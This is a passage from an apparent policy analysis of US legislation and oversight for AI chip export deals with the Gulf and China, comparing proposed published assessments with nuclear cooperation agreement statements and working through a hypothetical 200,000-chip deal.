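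Under the amendment, the Department would have to report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it planned to use, and assess possible improvements every year from the second year to the fifth. Those yearly assessments would have to examine how well each method works, what it costs, whether it creates new security holes and how easily someone could tamper with it. The Department would also have to estimate how much a smuggler would need to spend to defeat the method on a large scale. Readers could compare that figure with the profit from smuggling, which would make it more informative than a statement that the controls are adequate.

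All these reports would have to be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, as in the nuclear process. The amendment would add a yearly Defense Department report on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits American chips. It would start to fill the kind of intelligence gap that weakened the computer reports, though it would cover only one branch of the Chinese military.

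The amendment has two weak points. The initial study would cover ways to detect chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but the required mechanism would only have to detect diversion to a country of concern. A location check could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia without detecting that a Chinese company was renting it. The amendment would also let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if foreign chips became available in "sufficient volume". The department would first have to send Congress a "detailed quantitative analysis", but the amendment does not define sufficient volume. For years, officials justified looser computer controls by claiming that the machines were widely available, a term they also left undefined.

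Beyond these reports, the mechanisms could help the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. Anyone assessing a later deal with the same buyer could then start from what happened to the previous shipment.

### The case for selling and the case for review

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave the main argument for selling. He said that having Chinese AI run on American chips, which gives Washington some leverage, was better than pushing China to build its own. On this view, strict controls had given the Chinese market to Huawei and Cambricon and cost American companies revenue. Sacks also agreed with a social media post that called the House bill an attack on presidential authority. Huang publicly opposed the bill.

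Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable US export controls, so its drive for self-reliance does not depend on such controls. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If that is right, Chinese companies cannot soon replace the chips that the controls prevent them from buying.

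Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 complicates both arguments. If Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers from competition, Chinese officials agree with Sacks that American chips would slow those companies down. But several analysts, including McGuire, think Beijing is holding out for better chips. A vice chairman of China's semiconductor association said in January that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken the country's determination to innovate independently. To write the strategy the Senate bill requires, the U.S. government would have to decide which explanation it believes and give Congress its evidence.

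The constitutional objection is weaker, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and the President's authority over exports comes largely from laws Congress passed. In 1998, for example, Congress took the licensing of commercial satellites away from the Commerce Department because of technology transfers to China.

Opponents' better argument is that a ban in statute can outlast the reasons for it, because repealing it takes another act of Congress. Khawam would prefer case-by-case review for the most advanced chips too, which would let a President quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. Supporters of a ban answer that review rarely stops a determined President, and the record of arms sales supports this.

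Companies have taken positions that match their interests. Nvidia and AMD would lose sales, while AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would receive the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". American Compass and other conservative groups without the same commercial stake also endorsed the House bill.

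### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Congress is trying to pass the main measures through the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Banks got a revised AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version the same month, and Beijing denounced the plan to add chip controls to the bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

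The revision seems to have weakened the assessments. In a summary printed in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office listed certifications that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users and uses, or enable unauthorized remote access. These are close to what exporters already certify under the January rule, except that the Commerce Department would now have to vouch for them. The summary does not mention the broad promise about military support, the underlying analyses or the alternative intelligence assessment. The ban on the most advanced chips, which had no end date in the earlier bill, would last 18 months.

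In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) reported that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Negotiators had already dropped another chip measure from the defense bill in 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first.

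This time the politics have moved against the companies. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed to include three bills in the defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment. Huang told Scott's committee the same day that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said Huang now claimed to support a measure that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require many data center customers abroad to use software that can track its chips for US government audits.

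The negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Faisal reported that it would give Congress 30 days to "block" licenses for less advanced chips, which may mean the negotiators restored the House's joint resolution. It was not yet public whether they had kept any requirement for written analysis.

Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren also wanted to know why the government had allowed the sales. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Unlike Huang, Lutnick could tell senators what the Commerce Department had concluded about the risks before it changed the policy in January.

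## What a published assessment of a chip deal would contain

No US law requires the government to publish an assessment of a large chip sale to a friendly country. The nearest precedents differ in when an assessment is required, who writes it and how much of it the public can read.

| | Nuclear agreements | Computer thresholds after 1998 | Emirati chip purchases under the July 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate bill as introduced |
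|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proposed 123 agreement | A higher notification level for tier 3 countries | None | Each license for a buyer in, or owned from, a country of concern |
| Author | State Department | The President, and since 2017 the Commerce Department | No assessment; BIS wrote the rule | BIS |
| Required questions | Whether the text meets the nine criteria and the controls are adequate | Foreign supply, military uses, effect on US security | None | Military support, US supply, computing lead, national security |
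| Public part | Unclassified statement, which Congress customarily prints | Unclassified report | The rule and the list of buyers | None required |
| Secret part | Classified annex, plus the intelligence director's addendum | Classified supplement if necessary | Any security terms, which BIS has not published | Not specified |
| Outside review | Congress and the NRC; GAO audited the Russia statements | Congress; GAO reviewed six reports | None before the rule took effect | Two committees, usually for 30 days |
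| Later checks | None required | A new report only at the next increase | G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise | None expressly required |

The last row has the largest gap. Apart from the expiry date for G42, nothing in the four columns forces an official to check whether the original judgment was right.

### An invented deal

In a hypothetical deal, a company backed by a partner country's government orders 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a new campus. It will own the buildings and half of the chips, and an American cloud company will own and run the other half. Both companies plan to rent computing power to customers abroad.

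*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) is the closest thing to a published list of questions for such a deal. They wrote it to help observers judge the Gulf agreements, and expected the governments to withhold many of the details. An official assessment could answer similar questions, but someone would first have to decide which answers to publish. One possible division is below.

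| Subject | Published statement | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and owner | Chip model, number, delivery dates, owners of chips and buildings | Prices and serial numbers |
| End users | Types of permitted and barred users, including armed forces | Names of military and intelligence users |
| Ties to countries of concern | Shareholdings, investments, Chinese equipment on site | Intelligence on executives and hidden links |
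| Physical and network security | Security standard, inspectors' access rights, overall audit results | Building plans and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Smuggling record | Number of checks, confirmed diversions, the partner's response | Open investigations and tracking methods |
| Remote customers | Share of computing power by customers' home country, rules for large users | Customer names and usage records |
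| Balance of computing power | Comparison with US and Chinese totals, with assumptions | Intelligence estimates of Chinese capacity |
| Remedies for a breach | What happens after each kind of breach, and who decides | Plans for a confrontation with the partner |

The annex should separate secrets that would help a thief or expose an intelligence source from business secrets, such as prices and customer names. Congress might reasonably decide to release some of the business secrets later. A fact should not go in the annex only because it would embarrass the partner.

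Officials can often publish a result without the details behind it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a public summary of a classified audit, reported that American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 to check the security of US nuclear material abroad. The sites met international guidelines on 27 visits and failed on 21, and the results of the other seven are unknown. The summary showed that failures were common without revealing how to break into a particular site.

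### Working through the questions

The author would have to convert the number of chips into computing power and divide it among the owners, because the count alone means little. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put Nvidia's GB200, a close relative of the GB300, at about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. By that measure, the campus would have the computing power of 500,000 H100s. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk. They warned that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centers on the scale of the leading AI developers.

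The whole order is over that line, but the local company's half, 250,000 H100-equivalents, is under it. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, splitting the chips between owners reduces the risk, although a government could still try to seize and combine them. The author should therefore give both figures. The line dates from May 2025, so the author would also need to compare the campus with the largest data centers at the time of the deal.

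Since armed forces may be among the approved end users, the author would have to explain what a military could do with these chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy mention nuclear weapons modeling as one use for tens of thousands of chips, and note that an American weapons laboratory runs its simulations on 44,000 AMD processors. But physical simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 is poor at it. Nvidia's specifications imply about 1.4 trillion such operations per second for each chip, compared with 33 trillion for its newer Rubin chip. A campus of GB300s would be much better suited to training AI models or sifting intercepted messages than to running traditional weapons codes. If the buyer later replaced them with Rubins, that part of the assessment would be out of date.

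Much of the evidence on ties to China is already public. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would require large buyers to cut ownership links to Chinese investors and remove networking equipment made by blacklisted companies such as Huawei. The author should list such ties and explain how each could give China access to the chips or to the models trained on them, since a small passive shareholding gives far less access than a contract to maintain the network. The underlying intelligence would go into the annex. Republican lawmakers made a similar request in July 2024, for an intelligence assessment of Microsoft's investment in G42, according to Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026).

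For network security, the two Carnegie authors propose following the National Security Agency's guidance on running AI systems safely and using the protections that federal contractors apply to unclassified data. That would be a sensible minimum for a commercial data center. It may not stop a foreign intelligence service determined to get a valuable model, so whoever writes the assessment should name the attackers the standard is supposed to keep out.

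A partner's smuggling record is hard to measure because the number of known diversions depends partly on how many shipments are checked. Hussain, who describes the Emirates as a key transshipment point for smuggled chips, proposes that Washington set the volume of future shipments partly by how often it suspects diversions to China. Location trackers and a report on each shipment would supply the data. This would give the partner a reason to prevent smuggling, but it could also discourage the partner from looking for it. A country that checks 1,000 shipments and finds ten diversions may be safer than one that checks ten and finds none. The published statement should therefore give the number of checks alongside the number of diversions, and describe what the partner did after each discovery.

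The assessment would end with the balance of computing power. The campus would have about three-quarters as much computing capacity as the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China through 2025. How much that matters depends on who uses it, so the author could calculate the balance for a partner that serves mainly American and allied customers, one that rents a large share to Chinese companies, and one that breaks with Washington after delivery. The author would also have to say whether the chips would otherwise have gone into use in American data centers or sat idle there until electricity was available.

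### Stolen chips and rented chips

Suppose that smugglers divert 2 percent of the order. The loss is

200,000 × 0.02 = 4,000 chips.

The GB300 system comes as a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips, so 4,000 chips fill about 56 racks. Removing that many from a working data center unnoticed would be difficult, and smugglers would probably do better to take them before installation. Either way, an inspector with a list of serial numbers could discover the loss.

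Now suppose that every chip stays where it belongs, but a customer with hidden owners rents a tenth of them for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the customer gets 40 percent of the maximum. The total is

20,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

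The figure for chip speed needs care because manufacturers advertise the highest one. Nvidia lists 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 GB300s in the 16-bit format, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles the rate by skipping zeros in the model. Without it the rate is 2.5 × 10^15, the same as *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives for the older GB200.

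The GB300 is also no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. Nvidia rates Rubin at 4 × 10^15 operations per second without sparsity, which would raise the total for the same rental to about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. In the less precise 8-bit format, Rubin's rate is 17.5 × 10^15 and the total would be about 1.1 × 10^27. An official who wrote only "operations per second", without the number format, could be wrong by a factor of about four.

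The rental would be enough to train a very capable model. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited a clarification that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Even if the hidden customer got only 25 percent of the chips' maximum output instead of 40, the rental would supply about 10^26 operations.

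A customer with $173 million could not necessarily copy Anthropic's models. (Renting 20,000 chips for 90 days would cost that much at $4 per chip-hour, the retail price SemiAnalysis gives for the GB200.) As another commenter in the same discussion pointed out, "most" means that the largest models may have used more. Kaplan also credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and a customer without them would get a weaker model from the same computation. But methods spread, and a customer with good researchers may mainly lack chips.

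The 4,000 stolen chips, running at the same rate, would need 450 days to do the work the rented chips do in 90. Theft is still a serious loss, because the thief would keep the chips for years. But the rental would do its damage sooner, and counting the chips would not reveal it. An inspector who visited on the first and last days would find all 200,000 chips in their racks. By then the customer would have copied the finished model over the network and ended the contract.

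An inspector would have to account for time as well as hardware to detect the rental. Over 90 days, the campus has 432 million chip-hours available. The two operators could report how many they sold to each customer, how many they used themselves and how many went unused. The hidden customer's share would be 43.2 million. If the operators left those hours out, the totals would not add up unless they also lied about idle time, and electricity records could help expose that lie. At SemiAnalysis's figure for the GB200 of about 1.87 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, the rented chips alone would need about 37 megawatts.

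Even a truthful total would not show who the customer is. By the 16-bit figure, about 300 GB300s reach the licensing threshold for Chinese customers in BIS's November rule, and the hypothetical rental is more than 60 times that size. The operators could hardly overlook it if they knew who owned the customer, so the assessment would have to describe how they establish ownership and whether anyone independent checks their findings.

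The assessment would also have to state which uses of the chips are a concern. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would bar Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely and from military and intelligence work, but would let them keep using ordinary cloud services, because Chinese dependence on foreign suppliers benefits the United States. Enforcing this distinction requires some knowledge of what customers are running. Operators can often recognize the training of a large model without reading the customer's data, because it usually keeps one large block of connected chips busy for weeks.

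### Remedies that arrive in time

At the assumed rate, the hidden customer would pass 10^26 operations after 58 days. A quarterly usage report would reach Washington too late to prevent this. Operators of a campus like this one would need to report usage at least monthly and give notice before allocating a large block of chips to any new customer. The published statement could include both deadlines.

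Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat of refusing future export licenses the strongest tool, since chips need replacing every three to five years. In the invented deal, the government could release the chips in four batches of 50,000, holding each later batch until the serial numbers and chip-hours for the earlier ones were accounted for. After the last batch, it could threaten only to withhold the next generation of chips.

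The assessment should list remedies short of cancelling the whole deal, such as suspending a customer or delaying a batch of chips. The nuclear agreements show the risk of relying on a drastic remedy. Officials told GAO that the US government had never used its right to take back exports after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards. If cancelling a chip deal is the only remedy, a government will probably do nothing about smaller breaches, such as a partner filing its usage reports late or letting one doubtful customer through. The assessment should also identify breaches that no remedy can undo, such as the copying of a model, since cutting off the buyer's chips would not retrieve the copy.

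### Rules for the review

The Commerce Department would be the obvious author because BIS has the license records, but it would be judging a sale that it wants to approve or has been told to approve. The Director of National Intelligence could reduce this conflict of interest by writing the sections on foreign ties and smuggling separately, as the Director already does with the addendum on nuclear export controls. GAO's two audits of the Russia statements suggest four further rules.

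Every reviewing agency should get at least 30 days with a complete draft. The State Department's 2010 procedures set a similar period but let the National Security Council override it. For chip deals, Congress could allow only the President to shorten the period, in writing and with a copy to the committees. The period would not start if the draft had blanks, like the 2010 documents on Russia.

Reviewers should also approve the text that Congress will receive. Each would sign a numbered version, and any later substantive change would go back to all of them, marked, for another five days. The NRC's 2008 vote on an outdated annex would not have counted under this rule.

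An agency that still objects at the end should be able to attach its objection in its own words, in the public statement if the material is unclassified. Silence would not count as consent. The State Department never adopted this recommendation. One drawback is that authors who fear a published dissent may weaken a clear judgment until everybody can sign it. Congress would still be better off than it is with a single text that doesn't show who disagreed.

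The last rule is to name the office responsible for each document and each question. In the invented deal, the Defense Department would be responsible for questions about military uses, the Energy Department for weapons modeling, and BIS for ownership and past license violations. One office should have the separate job of identifying what the draft leaves out. In 2008 the intelligence agencies checked the sentences they were given but, by their own account, had no time to look for omissions.

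### Keeping the assessment current

Even a good assessment describes a campus before most of the chips have arrived. A nuclear agreement shows what can happen when no later review is required. In 1995 the assessment statement for an agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, estimated that plants in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of plutonium subject to US conditions over the next 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded in 2011 that US officials had no way to tell which European countries or plants held that plutonium.

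The records on highly enriched uranium were no better. In 1992 Congress asked for the location and status of all American highly enriched uranium abroad. The NRC and other agencies could verify the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or about 7 percent. Their figures matched the partner's in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner did not answer in time. The 1993 report to Congress said that work on the mismatches was under way, but GAO found no sign that anyone had updated the report.

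The officials who ran the government's database of nuclear exports considered it an accurate record of what had left the country. They warned against using it to estimate the material's current location, because nobody collected data on what happened to the material after it arrived. BIS could end up in the same position with chips if it kept only its license files, which record what a buyer may import but not which chips are running today or for whom.

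Most of the nuclear agreements let the United States ask for an inventory. It did so every year with only five partners, and it exchanged detailed figures for each facility with only one of them. The agreements also gave American officials no right to inspect security, so they had to ask permission. In recent years they had secured some visits by using a pending export license as leverage.

None of this proves that any material was missing. The Energy Department told GAO that it knew of no theft of US material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when someone took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. The agencies generally rejected GAO's recommendations and called yearly reconciliations with every partner unnecessary. They could also rely to some extent on the IAEA, whose inspectors check nuclear material wherever it came from. No international body inspects AI chips, so if the seller's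 government does not track them, probably nobody outside the buyer's country will.

For the hypothetical campus, the author would publish an annual update giving the number of chips installed, the chip-hours reconciled, the security visits made and any breaches. The author would have to publish one sooner after a change of owner, a new generation of chips, a confirmed diversion or new evidence about how much computation a dangerous model takes. For example, before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, an official might reasonably have considered a rental of 10^26 operations too small to matter much.

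The deal would have to include the duty to report from the start. Energy officials told GAO that tracking US nuclear material systematically would mean renegotiating the agreements. Such tracking is feasible, since Australia reconciles its records with every country that buys its uranium and reports to its parliament each year on where the material is. American officials objected that facility-by-facility accounting with Australia would require the United States to report on hundreds of its own sites holding Australian material. That objection hardly applies to chips, which in deals like this one travel in only one direction.

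## Arguments for and against requiring a published assessment

The case for making the government publish an assessment of large chip deals rests on four premises:

1. A large chip deal can affect national security for years.
2. The agencies that approve such deals have reasons to favor them.
3. A written public analysis exposes weak reasoning.
4. The benefit of exposing it exceeds the cost of the delay and the disclosure.

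The first two arguments hold up well for the largest deals, and good evidence supports the third. The fourth is the hardest to defend because it depends on whether an assessment ever changes what a government does.

### How long a chip deal matters

Opponents can point out that AI chips need replacing every few years, while a reactor runs for decades. Chips are also used mostly for ordinary work, such as translating documents or recommending videos. If officials had to rule out every military use before approving a sale, they could approve almost no sales.

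But a deal's effects can outlast its hardware. A model trained on the chips may still be usable after they wear out, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. The buyer also keeps the buildings, power supply and experienced staff, which make the next order of chips easier to use.

The chips' short life is a better argument against slow reviews than against published assessments. Thirty days is about 2 percent of a four-year working life, and six months is about 12 percent. The share of value lost is greater, because chips are worth most when they are new. Yet reviews can already take this long without producing anything public. Nvidia said the review and licensing of its H200 sales to China took more than half a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story. Officials could write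 an assessment during such a review and add little delay. For the listed buyers in the Emirates, who no longer need a license, any review would be a new delay.

The ordinary uses of AI chips are a good reason to exempt small sales, such as a university's order of 500 chips, from the assessment requirement.

### Why officials might favor a sale

Officials can favor a sale without being corrupt. A big order earns money for American companies and pleases a partner, and the President may already have announced it. The government also takes a share of H200 sales. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, described the arrangement in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) posted in November. The chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review, the government collects a 25 percent tariff,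 and the Commerce Department licenses their export to China. If the Department refuses the licenses, the government loses that revenue.

Wyden and Neal also allege that Nvidia and Jensen Huang, its former chief executive, directed at least $26 million toward President Trump's personal priorities, including the White House ballroom, before Trump allowed the sales. They are opposition politicians at the start of an investigation, and they have not shown that the money influenced any license. The government has a financial interest in approving sales whether or not they are right.

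Defenders of the Commerce Department can answer that it refuses many requests. By May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties, or about 26 percent. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said this did not look like indiscriminate approval, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS added that several agencies take part in its decisions. This is fair evidence that approval was not automatic, but it does not show that the approved buyers were safe. The January rule's cap on volume could also have led to refusals even if nobody had examined the buyers closely.

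### What outsiders can find

Those figures are public because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of 21 license applications on November 19, an unusual disclosure that let outsiders test some of the reasoning behind the sales.

Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr. Some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, which committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had already reported that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire told Reuters that this made him doubt there had been any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

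The records are inconclusive. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Mast raised BIS approval of sales to the two suspicious companies only as a possibility ("if"), while Wyden and Neal wrote that the Department had approved buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses. A published explanation could have cleared this up by stating which buyers BIS had approved and whether anyone had visited them. Even so, a company name and an address were enough for reporters to challenge a "low" rating. GAO had checked the President's 2001 computer report similarly, by calling the manufacturers named in it.

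One objection is that officials have no agreed criteria for judging a chip deal. Nuclear agreements have nine, but officials have no set method for the harder question of whether the nuclear controls are adequate. BIS could also adapt many of the requirements in its January rule on China to suit the Gulf. The first few assessments would still be hard to compare, and an agency could choose whichever measures made a deal look best. Congress could limit this by requiring every assessment to answer the same questions, as it did for computer exports.

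The lack of an international inspectorate for chips is a more serious problem. The State Department can base its assessment on IAEA inspections, but an official writing about chips may have only the buyer's promises and the seller's records. An assessment cannot replace inspections, but it can state who will check the buyer, how often and with what right of entry, so readers could see if no one will. Preparing assessments would also require money. CEPA, a Washington research group, described the agency that would have to enforce the Gulf deals' security rules as understaffed and underfunded. If Congress required assessments without providing new staff, BIS might have to take people away from checking shipments.

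### What the confidentiality rules allow

Exporters also object that license applications are too numerous to assess and too sensitive to publish. The first objection is weak for large deals, because Nvidia and AMD sought permission for those 3.4 million chips in 21 applications, an average of about 160,000 each.

The second argument has a long history. In a 1980s case published on Justia, the Commerce Department refused to identify license holders, partly because their names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke raises a newer concern, that suppliers may not know their products are going to restricted buyers and may object when they find out.

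The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects the license application, the license, the decision and related information from disclosure, but leaves several ways to release them. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*.

| | Access to license information | Power to make it public |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Commerce | Full | Yes, after finding that release is in the national interest |
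| Congressional committee with jurisdiction | On request by its chair or senior minority member | For confidential material, only if the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest |
| GAO | Yes | For confidential material, no, though it can report to Congress |

Lutnick could therefore publish the security terms for G42 and Humain if he found that this served the national interest. The same rule would hinder a new requirement to publish assessments, since an author could hardly discuss a licensed deal without using license information. Congress would have to write an exception into the law.

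Mast's committee used the second route in November. It called the release the most detailed in the Act's history in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The minority cannot do this alone. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren used her right as a ranking member to demand documents about a gap in the controls on chip foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. She noted in her letter, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026), that outside experts had already raised the issue. She could not publish confidential documents without the full committee. She also had to know what to ask for, and public information helped.

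The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) made some of this reporting automatic. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the law responded to concerns in Congress about the transparency of BIS licensing. It requires the Commerce Department, if it has the funds, to report at least once a year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees. For each application, the report must name the exporter and the buyer, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of any end-use check, in which officials examine whether a buyer is following the rules. The first report was due in August 2026.

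The law requiring the Commerce Department to report export licensing information to Congress each year covers only buyers that are in an arms-embargoed country and also on BIS's Entity List or Military End-User List. It excludes the Gulf buyers and any company on the Pentagon's list that BIS has not also listed. The Department must report its decisions but does not have to explain them, and everything except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the committees could already have requested all of this information.

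Even this limited sharing worried exporters. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that if a report leaked, a company could sue, but its reputation would already have suffered. That risk is a reason to keep prices and customer names in a confidential annex, but a weaker reason to hide the size of a deal, which companies such as Humain announce themselves. The confidentiality rule for arms licenses, in the eCFR's *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information*, treats the countries, types and quantities involved separately from other information, and Congress could do the same for chips.

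The lack of published reasons matters more because the Export Control Reform Act also exempts export control decisions from the usual requirement for public comment and from the ordinary form of court review. The President must notify the two committees before amending the export regulations and explain the "intent and rationale", but does not have to publish the explanation. If the administration followed this rule in July, it has already written some kind of justification for the Emirati exemptions.

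### Offended partners and Chinese suppliers

A partner government may not like reading that its customs service is weak or that its ruler's companies have Chinese connections. The Saudi case suggests that some partners will accept this, since the State Department's statement recorded several awkward facts about the kingdom and the agreement is still expected to take effect. However, the Saudi government knew that every country seeking a nuclear agreement gets a statement. A chip assessment written for only one or two countries would look more like an accusation, so the requirement should apply to every partner whose deal exceeds a set size. A more likely problem is that officials would soften the text to avoid a quarrel.

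Published details could also help thieves or hostile intelligence services. A classified annex deals with most of this risk, but facts that are harmless on their own can become useful when combined, so officials would need some freedom to withhold them.

The administration's supporters worry more about losing the sale. According to CEPA, David Sacks argued that the Gulf deals would make American technology the global standard before competitors could catch up. On this view, Huawei will get the orders if Washington makes buyers wait. Since Chinese companies cannot yet supply chips on that scale, a buyer would gain little by abandoning a deal over a 30-day review. The worry is more reasonable over a longer period, because Chinese output may grow and a government that has to go through a public argument in Washington before every large purchase has a reason to develop a second supplier. That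 supports a short, fixed deadline and a review of the requirement after a few years.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the effect of an assessment. Take an order of 200,000 chips that would rent for $4 an hour each. A 30-day delay would cost at most

200,000 × 24 × 30 × $4 = $576 million.

This is a high estimate, because it assumes that every chip would have found a customer from the first day and that the whole review adds to the wait. If a serious failure, such as a rival training a dangerous model on the chips, would do $50 billion of harm, the assessment would be worth the delay if it reduced the chance of that failure by about 1.2 percentage points. If the harm were only $5 billion, the reduction would have to be about 12 percentage points. Nobody knows how large the harm would be. But if officials write the assessment and then do exactly what they would have done anyway,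 it will not reduce the chance of failure, and the delay will not be justified however large the harm.

### Whether a statement has ever changed a nuclear agreement

No assessment statement is publicly known to have stopped a 123 agreement or changed its text. President Bush withdrew the Russia agreement because of the war in Georgia, not because of the statement. That agreement later took effect, as did the 2015 agreement with China, and Trump had approved the Saudi agreement before Congress received the statement.

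Congress would not rely on the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement's reading of the reprocessing clause in the 1985 agreement with China, and it demanded a presidential certification. Congress deserves the credit for that requirement, but members had at least learned from the statement how the administration read the clause.

This record may understate the statement's influence. The State Department writes one only for an agreement that the administration wants, so the record would leave out any deal that officials dropped earlier because they could not defend it in writing. Negotiators might also drop a bad term for the same reason. Both effects are plausible, but neither would leave much evidence, and nobody has documented a case. The nine criteria and the fear of losing a vote in Congress could have the same effects without any statement.

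The strongest reason to doubt the value of requiring a published assessment is that officials who have already decided, as Defense Department staff believed they had in 2010, will write it to defend their decision. They can leave out what does not help, as critics say the State Department did with Saudi Arabia. Such a document may also do harm, because an official finding that the controls are adequate gives members of Congress an excuse to stop asking questions.

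The best reply is that a one-sided document is still useful if someone answers it. Judges learn from lawyers' one-sided briefs because each side files one. A government that writes down its reasons also commits itself to factual claims that others can check, either at the time or after something goes wrong. Without a statement, critics have to guess the reasons. But this only works if critics have enough information and time to respond, and if somebody can act on what they find. For example, GAO exposed the errors in the computer reports, but the thresholds still rose.

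It is too early to tell whether the November release will do better. BIS had issued its rule on remote access three days before the release. The day after the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the right chip restrictions were already in place. Two weeks later, Senator Tim Scott backed the chip measures in the defense bill, but by then there had been so many other revelations about Nvidia that the effect of the license records is hard to isolate.

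### Other ways to get the same benefit

If a published assessment mainly gives critics something to check, other measures might do that with less burden or influence a deal earlier.

| Option | What the public would see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefings | Usually nothing | Can change terms before a deal is final | Depends on the administration's cooperation |
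| Published security conditions | What the buyer must do | Quick and easy to check | Does not show whether the buyer can be trusted |
| Independent author | A fuller and less partial analysis | No need to defend the author's own deal | The author may lack access or influence |
| Duty for the largest deals only | A full assessment of a few deals | Limits delay and paperwork | Companies may split orders to avoid it |

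The evidence of influence on decisions is strongest for confidential briefings, because committee leaders use them to hold up arms sales. Khawam explains that administrations cooperate partly because they fear stricter laws. After the Trump administration bypassed review of Saudi arms sales in 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency power it had used. But because the briefings are confidential, the public cannot tell whether members are asking good questions. BIS said in November that it had long been open with Congress about H200 licenses. If so, private access did not prevent the approvals that members later condemned, although some may have objected in private.

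Publishing security conditions would be the easiest improvement. BIS has already done so for China, the Middle East Institute memo proposed it for the Gulf, and a list of conditions gives officials little room for slanted argument. According to CEPA, the Biden administration's approval of Microsoft's 2024 deal in the Emirates required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Readers could compare a condition this specific with what G42 had done, but they would not learn how likely the government thought a breach was or why it had accepted that risk.

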